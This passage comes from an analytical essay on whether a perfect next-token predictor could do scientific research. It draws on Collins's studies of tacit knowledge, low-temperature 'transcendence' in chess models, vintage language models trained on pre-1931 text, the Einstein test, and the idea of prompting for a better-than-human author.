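| Collective | It depends on a community's shared and changing judgements | Knowing which papers experts ignore | Collins thinks not, as far as anyone can foresee |

Most of the methods missing from published papers are relational tacit knowledge, which could be written down but has not been. More text would help, but it would always lag behind the research, because new techniques involve details that nobody has yet thought to mention.

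Somatic knowledge matters less to a text predictor than it may seem, since a predictor has no body to control. A perfect account of balance would not let it ride a bicycle, but it does not need to ride one. Somatic knowledge becomes a problem when a person has to perform a physical task by following the predictor's instructions.

Collins illustrates collective knowledge with a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on what people want from bread. His scientific example is a 1996 paper by the physicist Joe Weber, who claimed that gamma-ray bursts coincided with gravitational waves he had reported years earlier. Collins asked other physicists what they thought of the paper and found that he was the only one who had read it. It looked entirely respectable, but Weber had lost so much credibility that they ignored it.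 Nearly twenty years later, the paper passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server.

A predictor could not have learned from Weber's paper alone that physicists didn't take it seriously. If it were trained on the rest of the physics literature, it could learn something from the published dispute over his earlier claims and from how rarely later papers mentioned this one. But it would learn of the judgement late and only in part, because physicists had made it in conversation.

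*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* disputes that this kind of knowledge belongs to a collective, and explains it through people's social interactions. If that is right, each member knows only what they picked up from others, and a machine with enough of the same exposure might pick it up too. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland, so models can acquire enough of a society's shared knowledge to pass as a member in a short exchange. The judgements of a few dozen specialists are much harder to learn because they leave far less text.

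### The laboratories that tried to build a laser

The best-known evidence about tacit knowledge in science comes from a study of laboratories building the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes interviews with staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to in the summer of 1971. Collins later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped them.

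Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. One British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working device, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

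Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing knowledge. One said that he always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". In other cases, the experts didn't know what mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that they needed very precise machining, which it couldn't manage. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

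Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe another difficulty. The laser's circuit diagram showed a wire from a capacitor the size of a car battery to the upper electrode, but builders didn't know that the wire's length mattered. Those who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire long and its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) too high, so the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, as that group did, whether or not they understood why. Physicists later explained in writing why the capacitor's position mattered.

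A perfect predictor of the 1970 literature might have done better than those readers. Physicists had understood inductance for more than a century, so a reader who considered the length of the wire could have calculated its effect, even though the diagram lacked that information. But no such calculation would have shown that banister rail was good enough if the laser's own builders didn't understand how it worked.

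The study is limited as evidence about science in general. Collins said that a new, experimental field was unusually well suited to his point, and he accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without help. Many early articles were written mainly to claim priority. A later one gave scale drawings and part numbers, but the American laboratory that tried to follow it began by telephoning its authors.

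A second case took longer to resolve. Russian scientists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how little energy the crystal loses as it vibrates. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western laboratories took about 20 years, until 1999, to repeat the measurements, and attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### A sociologist among gravitational-wave physicists

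Collins's own career is a test of whether someone who can produce text indistinguishable from a researcher's can also do research. He spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, going to their conferences and talking physics over meals. He couldn't do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their detectors. But he thought he could make reasonable technical judgements, as peer reviewers and project managers do outside their own specialisms. He and his colleague Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to practise in the field. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes the kind of Turing test they proposed for it.

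Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes the first test on himself, which *Nature* reported in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and a second physicist in the field and Collins both answered them. The organisers sent both sets of answers, without names, to nine more gravitational-wave physicists, who knew that one set was Collins's. Seven said they couldn't tell which was which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

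He repeated the exercise in 2015, after being less involved in the field for several years. He answered eight new questions, and other people answered them too for comparison. Markers gave each answer one to four points without knowing who had written it, so the maximum total was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew the research | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
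|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew the research | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

The specialists gave Collins almost as many marks as they gave their colleagues, and far more than they gave trained scientists from the same department. Markers with no knowledge of the field could barely tell anyone apart. The result of an indistinguishability test therefore depends heavily on the judge, as the Direct Approach also assumes.

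Nine experts couldn't pick out a man who, by his own account, was unable to do a calculation in the field. This is a counterexample to the rule that anyone whose text is indistinguishable from a researcher's can do the research. *Experiments with interactional expertise* also reports that people who are well socialised in a specialist group's language are indistinguishable, in what they say, from people who also have the practical training. Blind people, who have spent their lives among the sighted, are much better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind.

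But seven short answers are much less text than a paper. If each ran to about 100 words, a judge saw roughly 930 tokens from each person. A judge with a slowdown factor of 50 could miss a divergence of about 0.09 nats per token, ten times what a 10,000-token paper allows. These judges probably did better than that, since a specialist had chosen the questions to be revealing. But the 2015 questions asked for explanations and judgements, not worked calculations, so they didn't test the ability Collins said he lacked. Writing a paper with a derivation in it would have revealed that he lacked it.

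The test therefore shows that fluent conversation doesn't imply research skill, but it leaves open whether perfect prediction of whole papers implies the skills needed to write what is in them. It counts most strongly against inferring practical skills, because someone who also learned the mathematics could write convincingly about a detector and still be unable to build one.

The same result also partly supports the other side. Managers use interactional expertise to direct specialists, so a predictor that acquired it might be able to direct an empirical programme if other people did the practical work. However, Collins acquired his mainly by talking with physicists, and it went out of date when he stopped. In 2015, he explained why detectors might be built underground by giving a reason that had been correct a decade earlier, and at first he thought the physicists were wrong. A predictor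 trained on text up to a fixed date would have the same problem.

### Collins on language models

Collins, a long-time critic of artificial intelligence, accepts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that language models are embedded in human language in a much more human-like way than programs with hand-written rules. He also argues in his own research that in some senses "language contains practice". But he objects that learning from the internet isn't the same as growing up in a society. For example, children learn in the family what counts as a lie, whereas developers correct a language model after it has learned from the internet.

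For science, the more important objection is that models can't take part in expert conversation. Collins and Thorne describe a small survey in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they would not follow up a professional-looking paper by a university physicist that challenged the standard detector design. They hadn't heard of the journal or the author, and the argument resembled old attacks on relativity. Most of these judgements depended on years of discussion within a closed group. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar judgements from written sources. But they argue that a model applying a statistical rule would also reject every radical new idea, while physicists sometimes consider a strange idea because they respect its author.

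They also claim that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down solutions to new problems. To test this, in April 2025 they gave 20 language models a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, which hold a car and two goats. The host opens another box to show a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. The new version takes place after an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching. All ten people whose answers the researchers analysed considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

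The puzzle is weak support for such a broad claim. The question never states what the contestant wants, so the models' answer is defensible. The people had also just read the original problem and its solution, which may have prompted them to look for what was different. Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the puzzle once people have discussed it and would explain that as more borrowing, so later success on it couldn't count against their claim. The fruit-grid experiment is better evidence on the general point, because base models inferred random layouts that no earlier text contained.

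The argument about access is stronger. If experts settle a question in conversation before anyone writes about it, no predictor can read the answer. Collins and Thorne note that future models may handle speech well enough to learn from such conversations, but they think a model would first need something like a general apprenticeship in physics, as Collins himself would have.

### Language models on practical laboratory questions

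The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) tests models on practical knowledge that specialists consider tacit. It contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with images. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions matched to their own specialisms, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

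This suggests that a model can learn much of what specialists regard as unwritten knowledge, including some troubleshooting knowledge, perhaps from pieces scattered across theses, forum posts and the methods sections of many papers. But o3 isn't a base model, and the experts' low average may mean that competent laboratories would disagree about the answers to some questions. The test was also conducted in words, like the one Collins passed without being able to do the work.

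In a randomized trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices do biology laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other could use the internet without them. The primary measure was the share of people who completed the whole series, which was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

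The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to nearly a doubling. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models but not a moderate one. Newer models may help more.

A language model resembles the intermediaries in the laser study, who had all the details but had never built the device. Collins found that such people couldn't pass on the skill. The trial is consistent with that finding, but it didn't include a group taught by experienced scientists, so it can't show how much such teaching would have added. It also tested only novices, and whether a predictor could direct empirical research depends more on what skilled technicians could do with its instructions.

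### Fields without hands, and laboratories without people

The objection from tacit knowledge is much weaker in fields where the work is done on paper or on a computer. In his 1974 paper, Collins argued that even algebra depends on tacit rules. A pupil has to know that "x" means the same in chalk and in print, but that it may stand for a different number in the next equation. He added that no list of past uses could serve as a guide to future ones. Language models have since learned to use "x" in new equations from past uses, without anyone giving them the rules. They could learn this skill from text because mathematicians exercise it in text.

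Tacit skill in mathematics is mostly judgement, such as a sense of which conjecture is worth a year's work. Mathematicians share some of this judgement only in conversation, and they rarely publish failed attempts. But a predictor doesn't need anyone to run a physical experiment to test a mathematical idea, and the same is largely true in theoretical physics and research on algorithms.

Experimental fields differ in how standardised their work is. Collins and Thorne call some sciences, such as molecular biology, "hypernormal". By the end of a doctorate, researchers in these sciences agree so completely on procedures that progress becomes a matter of solving many well-defined puzzles. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines couldn't contribute to the research front of such a science. On their account, unspoken skills would hinder machines most where methods are new or experts disagree.

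Automated laboratories, in which robots run programmed experiments, remove much of the need for physical skill in standard procedures. People must also write down details that a technician would fill in from habit, because the program must specify a value for every step. This puts into text some relational knowledge, which people could write down but usually don't. The robot's log also records its failures.

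Interpreting results can remain a problem after the manual work is automated. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders and took X-ray measurements, and software identified the products. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, partly because the software had probably mistaken known compounds with disordered atoms for new, ordered ones. People learn to read such measurements through practice, as they learn to make the diagnoses that Polanyi described.

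An automated laboratory can also vary only what its designers made adjustable. A robot that built TEA lasers from the circuit diagrams of 1970 could have tried thousands of voltages and gas mixtures while the capacitor stayed on the bench. To discover that the wire's length mattered, it would have needed a way to move the capacitor, and its designers would have had to think of that.

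## Whether a predictor can go beyond what humans have written

Even if researchers recorded every step of their work, so that no skill was missing from the text, some sceptics would still doubt that a predictor could do research. It learns to match what people have written, they argue, and the most important papers differ from everything before them. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) uses the example of special relativity, arguing that language models recombine what they were trained on, whereas Albert Einstein had to abandon the ideas about space and time that physicists held in 1905.

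### What could limit a predictor

A perfect predictor can write new papers, since nearly every paper sampled from it is a new text. The objection that a model can't exceed its data therefore requires the stronger claim that important papers have a probability of zero, or so close to zero that they would never appear. People who raise this objection may have several limits in mind.

| Supposed limit | What it would rule out | Does it bind a perfect predictor? |
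|---|---|---|
| The average author | Papers better than typical ones | Only on average, and only for papers sampled from scratch |
| The best author | Papers better than any that people have written | No |
| Everything the text implies | Facts that nobody could work out from the text | Yes |

The limit of the average author comes from the fact that human text is a mixture. If author a writes a share w_a of all papers, the probability of a paper x is

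P(x) = Σ_a w_a × P_a(x)

where P_a(x) is the probability that author a would write it. Papers sampled from this mixture are on average as good as human papers. But when the predictor continues a text that somebody else has started, the weights change, because a good opening probably comes from a good author. Given the first half of an excellent proof, a perfect predictor continues as an author capable of that half would. Prompts that name a superior author rely on the same effect.

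A perfect predictor could produce better papers than the best author has written, because it can sample anything that authors might have written. Suppose one paper in 100,000 in theoretical physics makes a major advance, and a predictor samples a billion papers. About 10,000 of them would make a major advance. Many would make the same one, but some might well be better than anything physicists have published. Somebody would still have to find them among the billion.

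Human text can also imply things that no author knew. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, who have poor circulation in their fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later supported him. A perfect predictor's probabilities would have to reflect this connection, because it affects what such a trial is likely to report. But the text it generated would seldom mention the connection unprompted, because human authors hadn't.

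### Past papers and next year's papers

A predictor that predicts past text perfectly may not do the same for next year's papers, because those will draw on this year's papers and on new experiments. Researchers usually measure a model's loss on text of the same kind and period as its training text, so a low loss is weak evidence that the model would predict later papers well.

Even a loss measured on next year's papers would hardly penalise a predictor for failing to foresee what is new in them. Suppose that a new method appears in 1% of next year's papers and the predictor expects it in 0.01%. The reducible loss from this mistake is

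0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats per paper

which is about 0.000006 nats per token in a paper of 5,600 tokens. If the model adapts once a paper has introduced the method, it could fail to foresee the method and still predict next year's papers very well on average.

When Barnett presented the Direct Approach, a reader objected that significant new papers don't come from the distribution of earlier ones, so the formula might measure only the ability to coherently rehash what people already know. Barnett called this a good point, but said he was concerned with reliable thinking over long texts, which is different from copying a distribution exactly. He added that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, which suggested to him that models learn the abilities that let people write, rather than merely emulating the text.

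The reply is plausible as a view of what models learn, but his calculation doesn't support it. The calculation starts from the divergence between a model and the distribution of its training text, so it doesn't estimate the compute needed to think beyond that text. The objection also allows that a model could write a new poem of a familiar kind. Another reader suggested testing the question more directly by giving a model only the information that Isaac Newton had before he formulated his laws of motion and seeing whether it reached equivalent insights.

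### Combining authors and cancelling their errors

Authors mostly write about what they know, so a predictor can do better overall than any one of them. Suppose a geometer gets 90% of the steps right in geometry and 50% in statistics, and a statistician does the reverse. On an equal mix of the two subjects, each gets 70% right. If the geometer writes all the geometry and the statistician all the statistics, a perfect predictor gets 90% right in both.

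This advantage disappears if every author is equally likely to write about every subject. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a perfect predictor then does no better than the best author it predicts, because its score is the average of the authors' scores. But they also show that it can outperform all of them if the sampling temperature is low.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a predictor's probabilities. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a temperature close to 0, the predictor almost always chooses the most likely option.

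Suppose 40% of authors choose the right next step in a proof. In one case, the mistakes are scattered, with 15% of authors choosing each of four wrong steps. In the other, 45% make the same mistake and 15% choose one other wrong step. The table shows how often the predictor takes the right step.

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | One common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 42% |
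| 0.25 | 93% | 38% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the authors. It removes mistakes that they make independently and reinforces a mistake that most of them share. This is a serious drawback for science because important papers often contradict what most experts believe. At a low temperature, the output of a predictor of physics writing from 1900 would support absolute time more consistently than physicists did then.

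Text sampled from a predictor at a low temperature no longer matches human text, even if the predictor is perfect. The improvement from lowering the temperature still comes entirely from probabilities the predictor learned by prediction, without any reward for good answers.

### A chess model stronger than its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion chess games that people played on Lichess in 2023. They trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in the record of a game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The training data included each game's moves and result, but no rules, board positions or ratings.

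Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500. At that level, it should score over 90% against the strongest players in its training data. The model trained on players up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass them.

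Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement in 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players' games. At each turn, they compared the move it made at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from relatively few positions, which is consistent with the low temperature mainly preventing blunders.

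The researchers think the model trained on the strongest players' games didn't improve because those players' moves were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They did measure less variety in stronger players' moves, but only in positions that occur often, which leaves out most of the middle game. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size can't play much above 1500 without seeing the board, since none of the three models played much above that rating.

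Low temperatures also improved several language models' answers in a reading comprehension test. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results show only that errors were removed, not that a model can find solutions no expert could devise. Many weak players would have considered the good chess moves. A low temperature would not help a predictor produce a proof that hardly any author would attempt, but fewer slips in arithmetic or logic would still make it more reliable than the researchers it learned from.

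### The "Novelty Horizon"

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, claim that language models can only interpolate between their training examples. They say that a model can't reliably do a task if any of these conditions holds:

- The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region that contains all the examples and every straight line between them.
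- The task needs causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training don't contain.
- The task concerns information that first appeared after the training data ended.

These conditions define the horizon in a way that assumes models can't extrapolate, which is the question in dispute. The conditions also rule out too much. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any new example lies outside the convex hull of even a very large training set, including examples that models handle well. The condition about dates would rule out forecasting new experiments, but Vivalt's models forecast unpublished treatment effects with some accuracy. The condition about causal reasoning amounts to saying that a model can't use reasoning it hasn't learned, which leaves open how much it can learn from text.

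Kimuya and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to generate measurements of a short circuit protected by diodes, then compared the output with real measurements. In the real data, the recorded resistance differed by about 0.006 ohms from voltage divided by current. In the generated data, the difference was about 5 × 10^-17 ohms. They interpret this as proof that the model doesn't understand measurement. But the model's program calculated the resistance by dividing voltage by current, so the difference could only be a rounding error, as it would be for any laboratory that calculated resistance this way.

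Some of the model's failures were real. Even with a full description of the procedure, its program produced voltages below 0.3 volts, lower than the measured ones. But the equation that Kimuya and colleagues used as their standard of physical truth fits their own measurements slightly worse than a constant would. They also date their GPT-5.2 to March 2024, before OpenAI released it, and they tested only one circuit and one model. They are right that invented measurements aren't evidence, but this follows from the limit on information in sampled papers, and that limit doesn't prevent a model from proposing a new theory or proving a new theorem.

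### Language models trained only on old text

A better test of whether a predictor can go beyond its training text is to withhold a known discovery from it. A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date, so researchers can check its ideas against what happened later.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their model talkie, the largest such model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on recent web pages.

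To see whether talkie could learn something its text didn't contain, Levine and colleagues tested vintage models on problems in the programming language Python. Each prompt included example programs, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than their modern counterparts, although they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter forward five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows an understanding of inverse functions, but the evidence is weak because the model changed only one character and had up to 100 attempts.

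They also measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Its loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The loss is hard to interpret as a measure of foresight, because descriptions of later events contain unfamiliar names and words even when the events were foreseeable.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of text from between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens came from a collection of Harvard Library books, and only 0.13% from a collection of Royal Society scientific papers. On 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, the model's surprisal rose after its 1913 cutoff, while that of a modern model stayed comparatively flat.

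Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on text up to 1900 to see whether it could work out later physics. The 1913 study compared the base versions of all three models on two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Random guessing scores about 25% on each.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
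|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| The 1913 model | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Some of these questions assume modern knowledge, which is unfair to models trained on older text. Levine and colleagues found that removing such questions from their own tests roughly halved the gap between talkie and its modern twin. But GPT-1900 was no better than guessing on the harder science questions. If a model that weak fails to discover relativity, we learn almost nothing about what a perfect predictor of the same text could do.

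Leakage of later text into the training data is the opposite problem, since it can make a model look more inventive than it is. Archives contain documents with wrong dates, and old books often carry modern introductions, footnotes or library stamps. An earlier version of talkie correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. The 13-billion-parameter version still reproduces some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, despite a program to filter out anachronistic documents. A model trained on text about the United Nations may also have been trained on text about nuclear fission, so a prediction of fission from talkie would prove little.

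Converting scans to text also introduces errors. In controlled experiments, a model trained on the output of standard text-recognition software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

Larger vintage models will help, but the amount of old text limits how good they can get. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a GPT-3.5-level model. By the Chinchilla formula, a model of any size trained on a trillion tokens would still have a reducible loss of 0.08 to 0.18 nats per token, depending on the constants. This is roughly 9 to 20 times the 0.009 nats that the Direct Approach requires for a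 10,000-token paper. The formula describes web text, and better training methods could lower the loss. Still, with training methods like those behind the formula, old text alone probably can't produce a nearly perfect predictor.

### Whether a model could discover relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This has become known as the Einstein test. *The Industrialization of Research* proposes a similar test for special relativity, using all the scientific data available up to 1905.

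Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that current language models would fail. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result. He thinks that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but that language models are "structurally incapable" of the abduction needed to produce a new theory.

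His main evidence is that Einstein had very little data to explain. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct, and would probably have used Vulcan to explain the drift too.

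Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof and realized they would feel no gravity. This led him to propose the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy argues that this step depended on imagined physical sensation, which a model trained on text lacks. He recommends training AI in simulated worlds where it can act, for instance by cutting a lift's cable and observing what happens inside.

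But Zahavy also thinks that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, then rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity.

This concession matters for Hassabis's version of the test, because Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to calculate how gravity bends light. Training data that included all the physics up to 1911 would already contain the leap that Zahavy thinks a model can't make. A test of that leap needs a cutoff before 1907. It also needs German training text, which talkie and the 1913 model largely lack.

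Zahavy's argument about missing data applies to a system that fits astronomical measurements. A text predictor also learns from physicists' arguments, which contained a conflict. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI might notice such a contradiction, but argues that choosing the right new assumption is a separate step.

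His claim that models are structurally incapable of abduction is too strong. Inferring a hidden cause from its effects is a form of abduction, and a perfect predictor has to do it whenever the cause affects the text. In the fruit-grid experiment, base models inferred a hidden layout from a single list. Inventing the equivalence principle is a much bigger step, though, because nobody had supplied the possible explanations. Einstein reported that words played no role in his thinking, but one person's account of his own mind doesn't show that imagining a sensation is the only way to reach the principle.

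Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that AI falls short in choosing questions and principles. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and give examples of AI finding solutions and equations but none of it finding a framework. They consider choosing the question a large part of the discovery, so a test that asks for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity leaves the AI much less to do.

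*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes AI's supposed inability to make Einstein's leap as still debated, since laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses that Google's Co-Scientist system generated. Those results count against the idea that models can only repeat what they have read. They don't settle whether a text predictor can go beyond what humans have written, because Co-Scientist adds a great deal to text prediction, and producing a hypothesis that is confirmed within an existing theory is a smaller step than producing a new theory.

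Even a perfect predictor would usually fail the Einstein test if it had only one attempt. Other physicists read much the same papers as Einstein, and some, including Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström, published rival theories of gravity that turned out to be wrong. If one in 200 of the gravity papers that physicists might have written after 1911 contained the right theory, a perfect predictor would write it about once in 200 attempts.

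The probabilities a model assigns would be more informative than a single attempt. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the sun would deflect starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds, and in 1915 his completed theory doubled this to about 1.7. Researchers could measure how much probability a model trained on text up to 1911 gives to each value in a description of a future eclipse expedition. They could also check any theory the model wrote against evidence available in 1911. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts, so researchers could calculate whether the theory explained the difference.

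## Prompting a predictor for a researcher better than any real one

A perfect predictor would usually fail the Einstein test, and an obvious fix is to ask it what a better physicist would write. In March 2023, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever disagreed. He said that with a smart enough base model, "you just ask it" what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said from the data of regular people. He thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

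The proposal relies on extrapolation. To predict human text well, a model has to learn how writing changes with the writer's ability, for instance how proofs by a student, a lecturer and a leading mathematician differ. If the differences follow a pattern, the model might extend it past the best real mathematician. But training rewards a model for continuing documents as people continued them. When someone in a real document asks what a very wise person would do, an ordinary person answers, so a perfect predictor would answer as forum users and advice columnists do.

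### Working out who wrote the prompt

The best continuation of a prompt depends on who probably wrote it. If a is a kind of author, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | prompt) ∝ P(a) × P(prompt | a)

where P(a) is the share of documents that such authors write and P(prompt | a) is the chance that one of their documents begins this way. The predictor continues as each kind of author in proportion to the result.

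Suppose a predictor is perfect for everything people wrote up to 2026, and its prompt is a header dated 2040 that announces a landmark paper by "the greatest living scientist". The first two columns of numbers in the table are assumptions, and the last follows from them.

| Who wrote the header | Share of all documents | Chance that such a document opens this way | Probability given the header |
|---|---|---|---|
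| A novelist | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 59% |
| A crank | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in a million | 29% |
| A parodist | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in a million | 12% |
| The author of a real landmark paper | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1.7 million |

The real author is so unlikely because the paper would need both a wrong date and a boast that no journal would print. The predictor therefore continues as a novelist or a crank 88% of the time. As a novelist, it might describe a lecture hall falling silent, and as a crank, it might present a personal theory of everything with misused equations. The assumed shares are guesses, but even if the real author's weight were 100,000 times larger, the predictor would continue as that author only about 6% of the time.

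Sampling more text doesn't improve the odds. Once the predictor has written a sentence about the silent lecture hall, the probability that the writer is a novelist rises to nearly 100%. Other samples may begin with a sentence that makes the scientist more likely, but the scientist's average probability over all possible continuations stays at one in 1.7 million.

To make the real scientist as likely as everyone else combined, the person writing the prompt would have to add text that is 1.7 million times more likely to come from the scientist than from the others. More praise doesn't help, because a novelist can type it just as easily. The first half of a correct and difficult proof would help a great deal, but the person writing the prompt would need to have it already.

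### Why a better predictor is harder to fool

A weaker predictor might respond to the scientific vocabulary and overlook the date and the boast. Suppose it estimates the chance that a landmark paper opens with this header at 1 in 10,000, which is too high. It would then write as a landmark paper's author 37% of the time. Sutskever's proposal, applied to a base model, needs a mistake of this kind. Training on real documents would correct the mistake, because the text that actually follows this header is fiction, crank theories and parody.

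Training puts only weak pressure on the model to correct this mistake, though. The mistake adds about 0.46 nats to the loss each time the header appears, and under the assumptions in the table, the header appears in fewer than two documents per 10 billion. A real model could keep making the mistake for a long time unless it learned to recognise authors in general, which helps it predict almost every document.

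Recent models are very good at recognising authors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Across 61 models, accuracy at telling human from AI writing and ideas correlated at 0.94 with general capability. Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of preprints that appeared after its training data ended. The models had been trained further after pretraining and were asked directly about authorship, so this is only indirect evidence of what a base model assumes when it continues a text.

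A date can also mislead the models. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it came before language models. When it used this argument on texts that an AI had written or rewritten from human ideas, its accuracy about the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. But dates seldom decided the answer. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, each of the three leading models they tested changed at most four of its verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

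### Asking for better or later researchers

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines the proposal in most detail. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a camera pointed at the internet would show. The prompt is treated as text the camera has seen, and the model infers what state of the world would have led to that text. For example, a user could supply a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for a document from a year later. To predict that document, the model would have to work out what the researcher did in between.

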